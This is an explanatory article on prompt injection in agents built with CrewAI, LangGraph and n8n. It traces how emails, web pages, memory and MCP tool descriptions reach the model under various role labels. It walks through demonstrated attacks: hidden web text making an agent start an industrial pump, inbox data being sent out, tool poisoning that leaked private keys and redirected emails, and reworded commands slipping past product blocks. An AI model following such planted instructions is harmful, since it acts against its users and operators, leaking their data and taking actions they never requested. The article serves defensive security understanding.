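# Prompt Injection in Agent Workflows Built with CrewAI, LangGraph and n8n

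## How an agent receives instructions and data

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts instructions in text that the software will pass to the model, and the model follows them instead of the developer's. With a plain chatbot, the damage is mostly limited to the conversation, such as a wrong answer or a leak of the developer's instructions. An agent can also read mailboxes, change records and send messages, so an injected instruction can make it take such actions.

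Most developers build agents with a framework, which supplies the loop in which the model runs, the connections to tools and memory, and often a way for several agents to pass work to each other. The framework also handles prompt assembly, combining templates, requests, memory and tool output into the model's input. CrewAI, LangGraph and n8n are well-known frameworks that suit different kinds of users.

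CrewAI is an open-source Python framework for building teams of agents. A developer gives each agent a role, a goal and a backstory, writes tasks with a description and an expected output, and groups the agents and tasks into a crew. The crew does its tasks in order or as a manager agent assigns them, and the output of one task can be used as input to the next. Its users are mostly programmers who want to split work between agents, such as having one gather material and another write it up, without coding the coordination themselves.

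LangGraph comes from LangChain, the company behind the older LangChain library, and takes more programming. A LangGraph workflow is a graph whose nodes are functions, some of which call a model, and whose edges determine which node runs next. The nodes share a state, which usually includes the messages so far. LangGraph can save that state as a checkpoint, so a run can stop for a person's approval and resume later. Software teams tend to choose LangGraph when they want close control over the path a workflow takes.

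n8n is a workflow automation platform from a Berlin company, and many of the people who use it write little code. They draw a workflow in a browser: each node does one job, such as watching a mailbox or adding a row to a spreadsheet, and connections carry data from node to node. Language models came to n8n after the ordinary automation did, in the form of an agent node to which the user attaches a model, a memory and tools. Operations, marketing and support staff use it alongside developers.

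### From messages to one sequence of tokens

In any framework, a request to a chat model normally starts as a list of messages. Each message has a role, which labels where its text comes from. The system role is for the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt. The user role is for requests, the assistant role is for the model's earlier output, and the tool role is for the text that tools return, called tool results.

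The model receives the list of messages as one sequence of tokens, the words or word fragments it reads and writes. Hugging Face, whose software library runs many open models, describes the conversion in its guide *Chat templates*. A chat template that comes with the model writes the messages out one after another and puts control tokens around or between them to mark the boundaries and the speakers. The conventions vary considerably. The guide compares two older models fine-tuned from the same base: one needs a pair of markers around each user message, and the other needs a speaker label before every message. Either model performs much worse with the wrong markers because it learned its own convention from training examples.

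Role markers are part of the text that the model continues. A template usually ends the input with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Hugging Face warns that if the developer leaves this marker out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. An operating system checks a program's permissions in separate code that the program cannot override, but there is no such check between a tool message and the model's next token.

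The markers offer some protection because the provider's software writes them, and a competent provider stops outsiders from inserting real ones. Model developers also train their models to give system text more weight than user text, and user text more weight than tool results. But this training doesn't guarantee that a model will do so every time, and the outsider still controls every word between the markers.

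In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how role labels affect models' internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role labels and trained simple classifiers, called role probes, to recover the label from the activations. Because the passages were identical, a probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave the models text whose style and label disagreed. In one model, the probes rated user-style text labelled as a tool result as 88% likely to be user text and 9% likely to be tool output.

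Attacks also succeeded more often when the mismatch was greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found a success rate of 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about roles and 70% where they measured the most. This evidence comes from open models because outsiders cannot access the activations of closed ones. It suggests that a correct label is one of several cues, and sometimes a weak one.

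### The agent loop

The running example is a support agent for an online shop. Its system prompt contains instructions to answer questions about orders and to disclose an order's details only to the customer who placed it. Its three tools fetch new emails, look up orders and send replies. A run goes roughly as follows.

1. The framework assembles the input: the system prompt, a description of each tool, and a request to deal with the new mail.
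2. The model writes a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The model executes nothing itself.
3. The framework's code reads the tool call, runs the matching function and collects what it returns, in this case the text of an email.
4. The framework adds that text to the input as a tool result and sends the whole input to the model again.
5. The model continues. It may propose an order lookup, then a reply to the customer, and each proposal goes through the same steps until the model writes a closing message with no tool call in it.

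*Agent hijacking* (Ward, McNamara and colleagues, 2024) traces the same cycle in LangChain with an agent that summarises a code change. The agent's first call lists the recent changes, its second fetches the latest one, and each result goes back to the model in a new prompt. Frameworks differ in details, but they all return tool output to the model's input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes agents the same way in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and notes that hostile text in this accumulated input could hijack the agent.

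A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the framework normally sends the history again each time. An email fetched early in a run therefore remains in the input for later decisions, including decisions about other emails if the agent handles several in one run. A tool call also does not record which sentence in the input prompted it, so a lookup prompted by a stranger's email can be identical to one prompted by the developer's instructions.

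Now suppose that one email opens with an ordinary complaint about a late parcel but later contains instructions for the agent to look up a different customer's order and include that customer's name, address and purchases in its reply. If the model treats these instructions as part of its task, it proposes the lookup, the framework runs it, and the personal data enters the model's input as a tool result. The agent then emails the data to the attacker, who has obtained it without breaking into any system or causing any tool to malfunction.

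The example resembles an early demonstration in which Ward and colleagues connected an agent to a Gmail account and told it to summarise incoming mail. A single outside email made the agent search the inbox for a message containing a secret and forward it to the attacker's address. They add that the attacker could also have made the agent delete the hostile email, so that the inbox's owner would see no trace of it. The demonstration used 2024 models, so it is weak evidence of how often a current model would comply, but the attack takes the same route through the agent's loop.

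The support agent is an attractive target because of its combination of permissions. In *Prompt injection*, his running series of posts on the subject, the software developer Willison names three properties that together expose an application to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. He calls the combination the "lethal trifecta". A support agent has all three because its job requires them. Willison concedes that the rule covers only theft. If the shop let the agent issue refunds or change delivery addresses, a hostile email could do harm without any data leaving.

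In the run above, the email arrives as a tool result. A workflow triggered by new mail may instead paste the email into the user message, depending on the framework and the developer's template.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a sentence, followed an instruction inside the sentence, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and argued that this was a security flaw, since companies were already building products by joining a fixed prompt to whatever a user typed. Within days, people on Twitter had found a recruitment startup's bot that answered posts about remote work, and got it to reveal its instructions and produce a threat against the president.

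These were all cases of direct prompt injection, in which the person who talks to the system types the hostile instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) examines indirect prompt injection, in which the user is innocent and an attacker places the instructions in data that the agent later reads, such as a web page, a document or an email. The attacker never needs access to the agent. The paper demonstrates the attack on Bing's chat assistant, which followed instructions hidden from human visitors on a web page, and on test applications built with GPT-4. It also describes the running example, a personal assistant that reads emails, has access to personal data and can send mail.

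Someone who manipulates a chatbot directly mostly gets things for themselves, while an indirect injection makes a system act against its own user or operator. The support email is an indirect injection. Anyone can write to the shop, but the shop gives the agent its task, and the email is material for the agent to process. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect injections that cause an agent to take harmful actions.

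Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two terms, as Willison (2024) complained. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to defeat the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted input. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces these definitions. By this standard, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text.

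Sources disagree on whether a jailbreak is a form of prompt injection. NIST treats a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack and says that an attacker could inject one to override a system prompt. Willison, in his collected notes, *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*, called a similar grouping in an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy a misclassification. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only when the text impersonates a role with more authority than its own.

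Willison's distinction is more useful for agents. Safety training teaches a model to refuse certain kinds of request, such as help with making drugs. But looking up an order and emailing the details to someone is routine work for the support agent, and a hostile request to do it is wrong only because of who asked and whose data it is. A model that refuses every known jailbreak could therefore still send the data to an attacker.

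### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a database attack known since the 1990s. Programs query most databases in SQL. A carelessly written web application builds its query by pasting a visitor's user name into a line of SQL. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a command, the quotation mark ends the name early and the database executes the command. In Willison's example, the command deletes the whole table of users.

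Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for a value, such as a name, and sends the value separately. The database can then treat the name only as a value, whatever characters it contains. This works because the database has a parser, which uses a fixed grammar to distinguish commands from values in a query.

Willison at first hoped for the same thing in language models, an interface with one slot for instructions and other slots for data. Niel Thiart pointed out to him that one GPT-3 model already had separate fields for instructions and input, but the model still followed instructions placed in the input field, so the separation existed only in the interface. By April 2023 Willison thought that such "parameterized prompts" were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the language models of the day. Four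 days after coining the term "prompt injection", he had already written in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably.

Prompt injection and SQL injection have a similar cause. NIST traces many weaknesses of these applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, and calls the flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection. But the defences against SQL injection do not carry over. A language model has no parser that could keep data out of the command, and any sentence in its input may affect the next token. There is also no short list of dangerous characters to neutralise, since an attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways.

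In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C argues that comparing the two is dangerous because language models do not separate instructions from data. A technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, he had noticed that experienced web security staff expected prompt injection to have a fix like the one for SQL injection. He wrote that detecting attacks, training models to favour real instructions and marking passages as data all try to impose a separation that the technology lacks, and that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. His argument applies to current models, not to every possible design, and it leaves room for defences that make attacks less likely to succeed.

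David C prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program that has more authority than the person making a request and is tricked into using it for him. The support agent is an example because it may read every order in the database, while the email's sender may read only his own. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that the trick will sometimes work. In the worst case, an attacker could do anything the agent's tools allow, which for the shop means searching its order records and sending mail in its name.

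## What the code and documentation show about prompt assembly

Models learn to rank text by its role, so the role a framework assigns to a stranger's email matters. Anyone can determine this role from the framework's documentation and source code without running an attack. It differs between CrewAI, LangGraph and n8n. It can also differ between two workflows in the same framework, because it depends on the developer's templates and the model.

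### CrewAI

CrewAI writes an agent's role, goal and backstory into the system message. The example template in *Customizing Prompts*, CrewAI's official guide for version 1.15.19, gives the role first, then the backstory, then the goal. The task goes into a separate user message, whose template has a single placeholder for it. In the running example, the shop's rule on disclosing orders would naturally go in the backstory.

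CrewAI then adds text that the developer did not write. An agent with tools is told to write a thought, then an action (the name of a tool), then the input for that action. An agent without tools is told that its job depends on using the right format. If the developer asks for structured output, CrewAI adds another instruction. CrewAI warns that developers may not know about these additions. The forum post *CrewAI Slices, Prompts and Control* describes copying out all the default texts in order to control them, and still finding extra pieces in the messages that reached the model. The additions are harmless in themselves, but they make it easy to misjudge what an agent's system message contains.

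Outside text can enter either the system message or the user message before the agent takes its first step. A program starts a crew with a set of inputs, and CrewAI substitutes them for placeholders in the task description. If the shop's own code fetches the email and supplies it as an input, the stranger's words become part of the task, in the same user message as the shop's request to answer the mail. CrewAI also substitutes inputs into the role, goal and backstory. If the developer puts the customer's name in the backstory to make replies sound friendlier, a stranger could write part of the system message, because senders choose their own display names.

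The outputs of earlier tasks also arrive in the user message. Suppose one of the shop's agents summarises the mail and another writes the replies. CrewAI adds the summary to the description of the reply task as context. If the summary repeats the hostile instructions, the second agent receives them next to the shop's own request, with nothing to mark them as a stranger's. Delegation has the same effect, because a manager agent hands over work by calling a tool, and the text it writes in that call becomes the other agent's task. CrewAI's memory feature also searches what the crew saved from earlier runs and adds the matches to the task. In all these cases, the label shows how the text reached the agent but not that a stranger wrote it.

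CrewAI offers a setting for o1, an older family of OpenAI models, that combines what would have been separate system and user messages into a single prompt. The disclosure rule and the task then have the same label, so the model can't use labels to rank one above the other.

In some of the guide's templates, the developer types Llama 3.3's control markers around the system and user text. This can work only if the software that serves the model treats markers inside a message as real. If it does, an email containing the same markers could appear to end the user's message and begin a new system message.

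#### Tool results in CrewAI

CrewAI has two ways of returning a tool's output to the model, and they label it differently. In the older one, a text-based loop, the model writes its tool call as ordinary text in the format described above. CrewAI's code then extracts the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool and adds the output after the word "Observation:". *LLMs not using function calling?* documents this behavior with recorded calls from CrewAI to the model. CrewAI requested tool calls in the prompt and parsed the reply, although OpenAI's interface had a dedicated mechanism for tool calls.

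Igi, in *Text Template added to 3rd Message of tool results*, listed the messages an agent accumulated during a series of web searches. A system message contained the agent's configuration, and a user message contained the task. Every search result was in an assistant message, so the model received text from external websites labeled as its own output. Igi did not name a version, and the list shows only one agent, but it is consistent with the text format that CrewAI still documents.

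Igi complained that CrewAI added its instructions on using tools to the end of every third search result, which seemed to confuse the model about what to search for next. This is also a problem for defending against prompt injection, because it puts real instructions from the framework in the same message as text from an unknown website. A model that ignored all instructions in search results would also ignore CrewAI's reminder.

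The newer way is native tool calling, in which the provider's interface has separate fields for calls and results. The model returns a structured call with an identifier, and the framework sends the tool's output back in a message with the tool role and the same identifier. The email is then at least labeled as tool output. CrewAI normally uses native calls with models that support them and the text-based loop with the rest.

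The change has not gone smoothly. *Bug in tool invocation for native function calling with Anthropic/Claude* describes a crew on version 1.9.3 in which Claude Opus 4.5 kept returning structured calls that CrewAI failed to run. According to CrewAI's release notes, version 1.15.7 made tool calling work through OpenAI's Responses API, and version 1.15.17, dated 19 August 2026, repaired native calls that had broken there. The notes for 1.15.18 list a fix that preserves message roles when a developer passes a whole conversation to a single agent. Before that release, CrewAI could apparently lose the roles on the way to the model, even if the developer had set them correctly.

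To find out which label an email receives, a developer therefore has to check the version, model and provider the crew uses. CrewAI supplies a few lines of code that print an agent's system and user prompts, but they run before the crew starts, so the output includes no tool results. Recording each call to the model with a tracing tool, which CrewAI also recommends, shows the rest of what the model receives, including those results.

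With the text-based loop, the support agent's model would receive the following input after the agent fetches the mail. HOSTILE TEXT stands for the attacker's instructions.

1. The system message contains the agent's role, its backstory with the disclosure rule, its goal, descriptions of the three tools, and CrewAI's format instructions.
2. The user message contains the task of dealing with new mail.
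3. The assistant message contains the model's own thought and its call to the email tool, then "Observation:", then the complaint about a late parcel, then HOSTILE TEXT.

With native calling, the assistant message ends after the call, and the complaint and HOSTILE TEXT appear in a separate tool message. The tool descriptions are also in a separate field of the request instead of in the system message.

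### LangGraph

LangGraph developers can write every node of the graph themselves or start from a ready-made agent. LangChain's *Agents* documents the current function for creating a ready-made agent, create_agent, which builds a LangGraph graph with one node that calls the model and another that runs tools. Version 1.1.3 of LangGraph's package of prebuilt components contains an older function for the same purpose, create_react_agent, and the tool node on its own.

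LangChain provides a structure called AgentState for the graph's state. It holds the list of messages, and developers can add their own fields, such as a customer number. A node normally returns new messages instead of editing the list directly, and a function called a reducer combines them with the existing ones. The usual reducer is add_messages, which the developer declares once, next to the message list, as in the sample code on Igor's KB Site. It appends each new message, or replaces an old one with the same identifier. Any checkpoint of the state contains the whole list, including any hostile emails, unless the developer writes code to trim it.

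According to *Tools and Agents*, an unofficial tutorial, the tool node reads the last message in the state, runs each tool call in it with the arguments the model gave, and returns a list of tool messages for the state. In LangChain's own example, a user asks which wireless headphones are most popular and whether they are in stock. The model calls a search tool, receives five products in a tool message, calls an inventory tool, receives a stock count in another tool message, and answers.

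Both results in the headphones example have the same label, although one could contain text by outside sellers and the other is a number from the company's own database. Similarly, the support agent's model receives both an order record and a stranger's email as tool messages, so even a correct role label doesn't distinguish the shop's text from an outsider's. A model that ignored all instructions in tool results would be safer, but a developer might want it to follow some of them, such as a note in the order record that the customer has asked to be contacted only by phone.

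#### The system prompt

LangGraph's ready-made agents keep the system prompt separate from the accumulated messages and add it when they call the model. LangChain's *How to add tools to chatbots*, a guide to the JavaScript version of the older function, states in a code comment that a prompt string becomes a system message placed before any other messages sent to the model. The support agent's disclosure rule therefore comes first in every call, however many emails have accumulated. If the developer supplies no system prompt, the current create_agent leaves the model to infer its task from the messages, and no text is labeled as the developer's.

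Developers can put text they didn't write in the system prompt. LangChain illustrates prompt caching, in which the provider stores a long text for reuse to reduce costs, with a literary assistant whose system message contains one line of instructions followed by the whole of *Pride and Prejudice*. The novel is harmless, but a developer who copied the pattern for a supplier's manual or a customer's file would be labelling that document's text as the developer's own.

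The system prompt can also change during a run. LangChain supports middleware, which is code that runs around each model call and can rewrite its contents. The official example checks whether the user is an expert or a beginner and picks a matching sentence on how technical the answers should be. This is safe because the outside value only selects between sentences the developer wrote. If the middleware pasted the value itself into the prompt, whoever controlled that value could write part of the system prompt.

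Error messages can also bring outside text into the prompt. In LangChain's error-handling example, the code catches a tool failure and returns a tool message containing the error text. When a tool contacts a remote server, that server may have written part of the error text. The text is correctly labeled as a tool message, but developers could easily overlook this route because they tend to think of error messages as coming from their own program.

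#### Adapters for different providers

LangChain's message objects are provider-neutral. An adapter converts them to each provider's format, which can change a message's role. OpenAI's chat interface has a tool role, so tool messages keep that role. Anthropic's has no tool role, so the Anthropic adapter puts a tool's output in a user message, inside a block whose type is tool result. It also merges neighbouring user and tool messages into one user message with several blocks.

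The same requirement affects CrewAI. A March 2026 release of the framework fixed a problem with grouping the results of parallel tool calls in a single user message. For a Claude model, then, the shop's request and a stranger's email may both be in user messages, distinguished only by block type. The provider's chat template, which outsiders cannot inspect, may still mark the block as clearly as another provider marks a tool message.

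Within LangChain, the label can also depend on whether the agent is of an older or newer type. Supermodel Tools' *_convert_agent_observation_to_messages()* reproduces a function that LangChain's older, text-based agents use to turn a tool's output into a message. For agents without structured function calls, it returns a human message, LangChain's name for a message in the user role. The comment at the top of the function incorrectly lists the return value as an AI message, which could mislead developers about the role. Supermodel Tools also reproduces the LangChain function for agents with native tool calls, which produces tool messages instead. Moving an old agent to the newer type would therefore change the label on every tool result, even if the tools and prompts stayed the same.

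A developer who writes a graph's nodes by hand doesn't have to follow any of this. One node could fetch the email with ordinary code, and the next could combine a fixed request and the email's text into a human message. LangGraph would allow this, and the model would receive the email as user text.

With create_agent and an email tool, the support agent's state and system prompt combine as follows.

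1. The system message, which the agent adds at the moment of the call, contains the developer's instructions and the disclosure rule.
2. The human message contains the request to deal with new mail.
3. The AI message contains the model's call to the email tool.
4. The tool message contains the complaint about a late parcel, then HOSTILE TEXT.

### n8n

An n8n user assembles the prompt by filling in fields on the node described on n8n's *AI Agent* page. According to n8n's unversioned *Tools Agent* page, these fields include the prompt, which becomes the user message, and an optional system message, which is sent to the agent before the conversation starts.

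The agent node in n8n has two prompt settings. It can take the prompt automatically from the previous node's chatInput field, which suits a chat window. Or the user can define the prompt in the agent node, either as fixed text or with an expression. An expression is code between double curly braces that n8n replaces with workflow data at run time.

Many automated workflows start from an event, without anyone typing a message. The support agent does this if each incoming email triggers it. *AI Agents in n8n*, an unofficial guide, contains nearly the same workflow. The workflow's system message describes the model as a customer support agent that will receive an email to categorise and answer. The user message is a single expression that inserts the email's body.

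In that design, the stranger writes the entire user message. The attack is still an indirect injection, but the model's input has the same form as in a direct one, with the developer's instructions in the system message and the attacker's words where a user's request would be. Training that ranks user text above tool results cannot help here and may do harm. The shop could put a fixed request before the expression in the prompt field, so that the user message introduces the email as material to process, but the email would still have the user label.

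Builders can easily arrive at this arrangement because n8n describes the prompt as the user's query or input from the chat, and a customer's email looks like both. The node has no field for untrusted data, so the builder has to put the email in the prompt or the system message, or supply it through a tool.

#### Expressions in the system message

*AI Agents in n8n* advises users to keep the system message the same from run to run and to use the user message for anything that changes. This is good practice, but n8n does not enforce it, and the system message field also accepts expressions. People have ordinary reasons to use them there, such as inserting today's date, the customer's name or a returns policy from a shared document.

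Some of these values come from outsiders, for example through a webhook, which is a web address to which other programs send data. n8n makes each field of that data available to later nodes. If the shop's contact form has a field for the customer's preferred language and the workflow pastes it into the system message, anybody who fills in the form can add text to that message. n8n finishes the substitution before it calls the model, so the model receives one continuous passage with no mark where the developer's words end and the customer's begin. This is probably the most serious mistake described in this section, because it puts a stranger's text under the system label, which models have learned to rank highest.

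#### Tool sub-nodes

An n8n agent's tools are sub-nodes that the workflow's builder attaches to it. n8n lists well over a hundred, including Gmail, Slack and Shopify, a general tool for web requests, and a tool that runs another n8n workflow. The $fromAI() function lets the model choose a parameter's value, such as the text of a reply, while the builder can fix the other parameters.

n8n's agent implements LangChain's tool-calling interface. LangChain's template for tool-calling agents puts the system message first, followed by the chat history, the new request, and a scratchpad that holds the tool calls and results of the current run. n8n's agent probably sends its messages in the same order, so if the support agent fetches its mail through a Gmail sub-node, the email should arrive as a tool message, as it does in LangGraph.

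n8n can also alter a tool's output before the model receives it. veganmosfet, in *Prompt Injection 101 with n8n*, connected an agent to a web request tool and turned on an option that converts a web page into plain text. The test page contained a paragraph in transparent letters, which a human visitor could not see. The conversion discarded the colour and kept the words, so the hidden paragraph reached the model looking like any other. Such a conversion saves tokens and makes a page easier for the model to read, but it also removes the formatting that could have revealed an attempt to hide something.

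An option on the agent node also passes images from the workflow to the model automatically, as image messages. If a customer attached a photograph of a damaged parcel, any writing in the photograph would reach the model, and a check of only the email's text would miss it.

Workflows often contain more than one agent. When an n8n user inserts the first agent's answer into the second agent's prompt, text that entered the workflow as a tool result becomes user text, as it does between tasks in CrewAI. In n8n, an agent's output can also include its intermediate steps. If the user inserts that whole output into a later prompt, the prompt may contain the original email, including the hostile part that the first agent's answer left out.

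#### Memory

A memory sub-node lets an n8n agent hold a conversation over several requests. According to n8n's page on the Tools Agent, memory does not persist between sessions. Within a session, LangChain's template puts the earlier exchanges between the system message and the new request. An email that a workflow pasted into one prompt may therefore reappear as a past user message in later requests in the same session.

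The effect depends largely on what the workflow treats as a session. If the shop gives each customer a separate session, a hostile sender's text returns to the prompt only when that sender writes again. If all emails share one session, the text stays in the history while the agent answers other customers, whose orders it has good reason to look up.

The role assigned to the conversation history is less certain. Sereno's forum post, *AI System, User, Assistant message question*, reported that n8n 1.82 sent the history inside the system message, which would have put users' earlier messages in the role meant for the developer's instructions. Another forum member questioned this description, and 1.82 is no longer a recent version, so the report is little more than a reason to inspect the logs.

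The user message may also contain text that no user wrote. In *Question About AI Agent node Logs (OpenAI Chat Model)*, Castillo noticed prompt text about tools and response formats in a log, although the workflow's only instructions were a short system message. A reply explained that n8n sent this text by default in a human message to tell the agent about its tools. The model therefore received the framework's instructions and the user's input under the same label.

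For a workflow that starts when an email arrives and pastes its body into the prompt field, the support agent's input is short.

1. The system message contains the developer's instructions and the disclosure rule.
2. The user message contains the complaint about a late parcel, then HOSTILE TEXT.

The model receives the attack before it has produced any output. If the workflow starts on a timer and the agent fetches the mail with a Gmail sub-node, the input has the same four messages as in LangGraph. If the developer has inserted the email's subject line into the system message, any HOSTILE TEXT an attacker writes in the subject line becomes part of the system message.

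### What reading code can establish

Code and documentation show where a piece of text ends up in the prompt, at least for one version and configuration. That is enough to identify some mistakes with certainty. For example, if an expression inserts a form field into the system message, outsiders can write part of that message. The developer can fix this without knowing how any model would react.

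Only tests can show whether a model obeys the text. A model might ignore hostile instructions in a user message because they look suspicious, but follow others in a correctly labelled tool message because they look like part of the job. Ye and colleagues found that the style of a text can outweigh its label, so the labels are not a sound basis for ranking the three frameworks by safety.

Labels also don't change what the tools can do. To stop a model's tool call from running, the developer has to add a restriction or an approval step, such as n8n's option to pause for a human decision.

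In the table below, "user" means the text has the same label as a genuine request from the shop. Entries for tool results give the role inside the framework, before an adapter moves the results into a user message for Anthropic's models.

| Source of the text | CrewAI | LangGraph | n8n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's standing instructions | System, or user if the developer turns the system prompt off | System | System |
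| Request from the shop or a chat user | User | User | User |
| Email or form field pasted in by a template | User in the task description; system in the role, goal or backstory | Whatever role the developer's code assigns | User in the prompt field; system in the system message field |
| Email or web page fetched by a tool | Assistant in the text-based loop; tool with native calls | Tool | Tool |
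| Output of an earlier agent | User when it serves as context for a later task | Original role in a shared message list, or whatever role the developer's code assigns | User or system, depending on the field that receives it |
| Earlier conversation or memory | User, as an addition to the task | Original roles, from the saved state | Probably the original user and assistant roles |
| Descriptions of tools | System in the text-based loop; a separate field with native calls | A separate field | A separate field |

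## Demonstrated paths for hostile instructions

Researchers have shown hostile instructions reaching agents by four paths: tool results, tool names and descriptions, stored memory and conversation, and messages from other agents. The paths differ in who can write the text, when the model reads it and how long it lasts. For example, anyone with an email address can put text in the support agent's tool results, but only someone who controls a tool server can write a tool description.

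Much of the evidence comes from demonstrations, in which a researcher builds or borrows a workflow, attacks it and reports the outcome. A single success proves that the path exists in that configuration, but it is poor evidence of how often the attack works. The researcher may have tried many wordings and published one that succeeded, and another model may respond differently to the same wording.

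### Results of tools and searches

Anyone who can publish a web page, send an email, share a file or fill in a form can write instructions that a tool later returns to the model. The instructions then normally stay in the model's context for the rest of the run. The page or email usually stays where it was, so a later run that fetches it receives the same instructions.

In November 2025, veganmosfet demonstrated an injection through a fetched web page on a self-hosted copy of n8n. The workflow had one agent, which could fetch web pages, and could read values and start a pump in a mock industrial control system. The agent had no memory, so the attack had to succeed within a single request. The user asked only for a summary of a web page, but the page included a transparent paragraph with instructions to start the pump.

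The workflow's only safeguards were a request in the system message that the agent prefer safe, read-only commands unless the user explicitly wanted something else, and a warning in the value-changing tool's description that the tool controlled real equipment.

The outcome depended on how veganmosfet worded the hidden paragraph. A bare instruction failed against GLM-4.6, an open model, which reported the instruction and left the user to decide whether to carry it out. A page that appeared to have failed to load, and presented starting the pump as part of the repair, worked on most of the open models and on GPT-4o, by then an old model. A longer deception worked on GPT-5. It was spread over two pages and presented as a puzzle that the agent had to solve before it could read the real content. In both successful versions, starting the pump looked like a step towards the summary the user had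 requested.

The demonstration shows that instructions on a web page could trigger a tool in an n8n workflow despite two written warnings, even with a model only a few months old. But veganmosfet doesn't report success rates or how many wordings failed before one worked.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an email attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which investigates a question over many steps and could connect to a user's Gmail account. One email with instructions hidden in tiny or white text made the agent send inbox data to the attacker. The user did not have to click on anything and saw no sign of the leak. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer or company network could not detect the leak. Radware sells security products and was reporting its own finding.

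Databases are easier to overlook because developers tend to think of them as their own. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) gives an illustrative example, rather than an experiment, in which an agent summarising products deletes a table after reading an instruction in one product's description. Still, customers write many of the fields in a shop's database, such as delivery notes and reviews, and the support agent's order lookup could return them alongside the shop's own data.

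Retrieval systems search a collection of documents for passages that resemble the user's question and add the best matches to the model's input, so the attacker also has to write text that the search will select. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment, PoisonedRAG, in which five planted texts per question were enough for a 90% attack success rate in a collection of millions. The models tested are out of date, but the experiment shows that a large collection offers little protection, because the search discards nearly all the legitimate documents before the model reads anything.

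#### How much the model and the setting matter

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as command-line agents, with instructions planted in file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and terminal output. The average attack success rate was 19.6%, but rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. A demonstration on one model could therefore be very misleading about another.

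When the text arrives can matter even more. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that depend on a service run by a hostile third-party developer. With GPT-5.4-mini, the same attack text succeeded in 8.9% of trials when it was in a static file, 35.6% when it was in a log, and 93.3% when the service returned it as an error message in response to the agent's own action. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%.

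An agent has to deal with an error before it can continue, which probably explains the difference. The result also suggests that the error messages LangChain's sample code passes to the model are more dangerous than an ordinary web page. When Fu and colleagues tried the attacks on two commercial coding agents, they still worked in 61.3% of trials with Codex and 58.7% with Claude Code. Both products blocked several texts that contained explicit commands, but rewording those texts as general diagnostic advice restored much of their success.

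### Tool names and descriptions

A model chooses between tools based on their names and descriptions. Developers write these for their own tools, but many agents also use tools written by others. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a common way to connect agents to such tools. When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends each tool's name, description and argument format, and the agent's software adds them to the model's input. n8n's MCP node connected veganmosfet's workflow to its mock control system.

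Whoever runs the server, or breaks into it, can write these descriptions. The model reads them before it calls any tool, and again at every step while the server stays connected.

*MCP Security Notification*, by Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of Invariant Labs (April 2025), introduced the term "tool poisoning" for attacks through tool descriptions. They gave Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read the user's private keys and a configuration file and pass their contents to the tool in an extra argument. The agent did so. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the full arguments, so the user could not see the keys.

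In another experiment, the agent was connected to a trusted server for sending email and a malicious one with the adding tool. This time the adding tool's description contained a false rule about how the email tool worked. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The malicious tool never had to run, and the only sign of the attack in the log was in the arguments of the email call. The support agent would be open to the same attack if, for example, the shop connected it to a stranger's currency converter.

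Checking a server once is not enough because, as Invariant Labs points out, the server can change a tool description after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs recommends that the agent's software store a checksum of each description so that it can detect changes. Willison sees tool poisoning as another confused deputy problem.

Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, reported no success rates. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports rates for 20 model settings, using 353 genuine tools from 45 working MCP servers and 1,348 test cases with poisoned tool descriptions. An attack counted as successful only if the model called a legitimate tool to do the harm. The average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for o1-mini, a model from 2024. Among models released in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 59.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 34.3%.

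The most successful kind of attack changed an argument in a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, and worked in 46.7% of cases on average. Models rarely refused. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. Greater ability didn't help either. Qwen3-8B followed 14.0% of the poisoned descriptions with reasoning off and 41.8% with it on.

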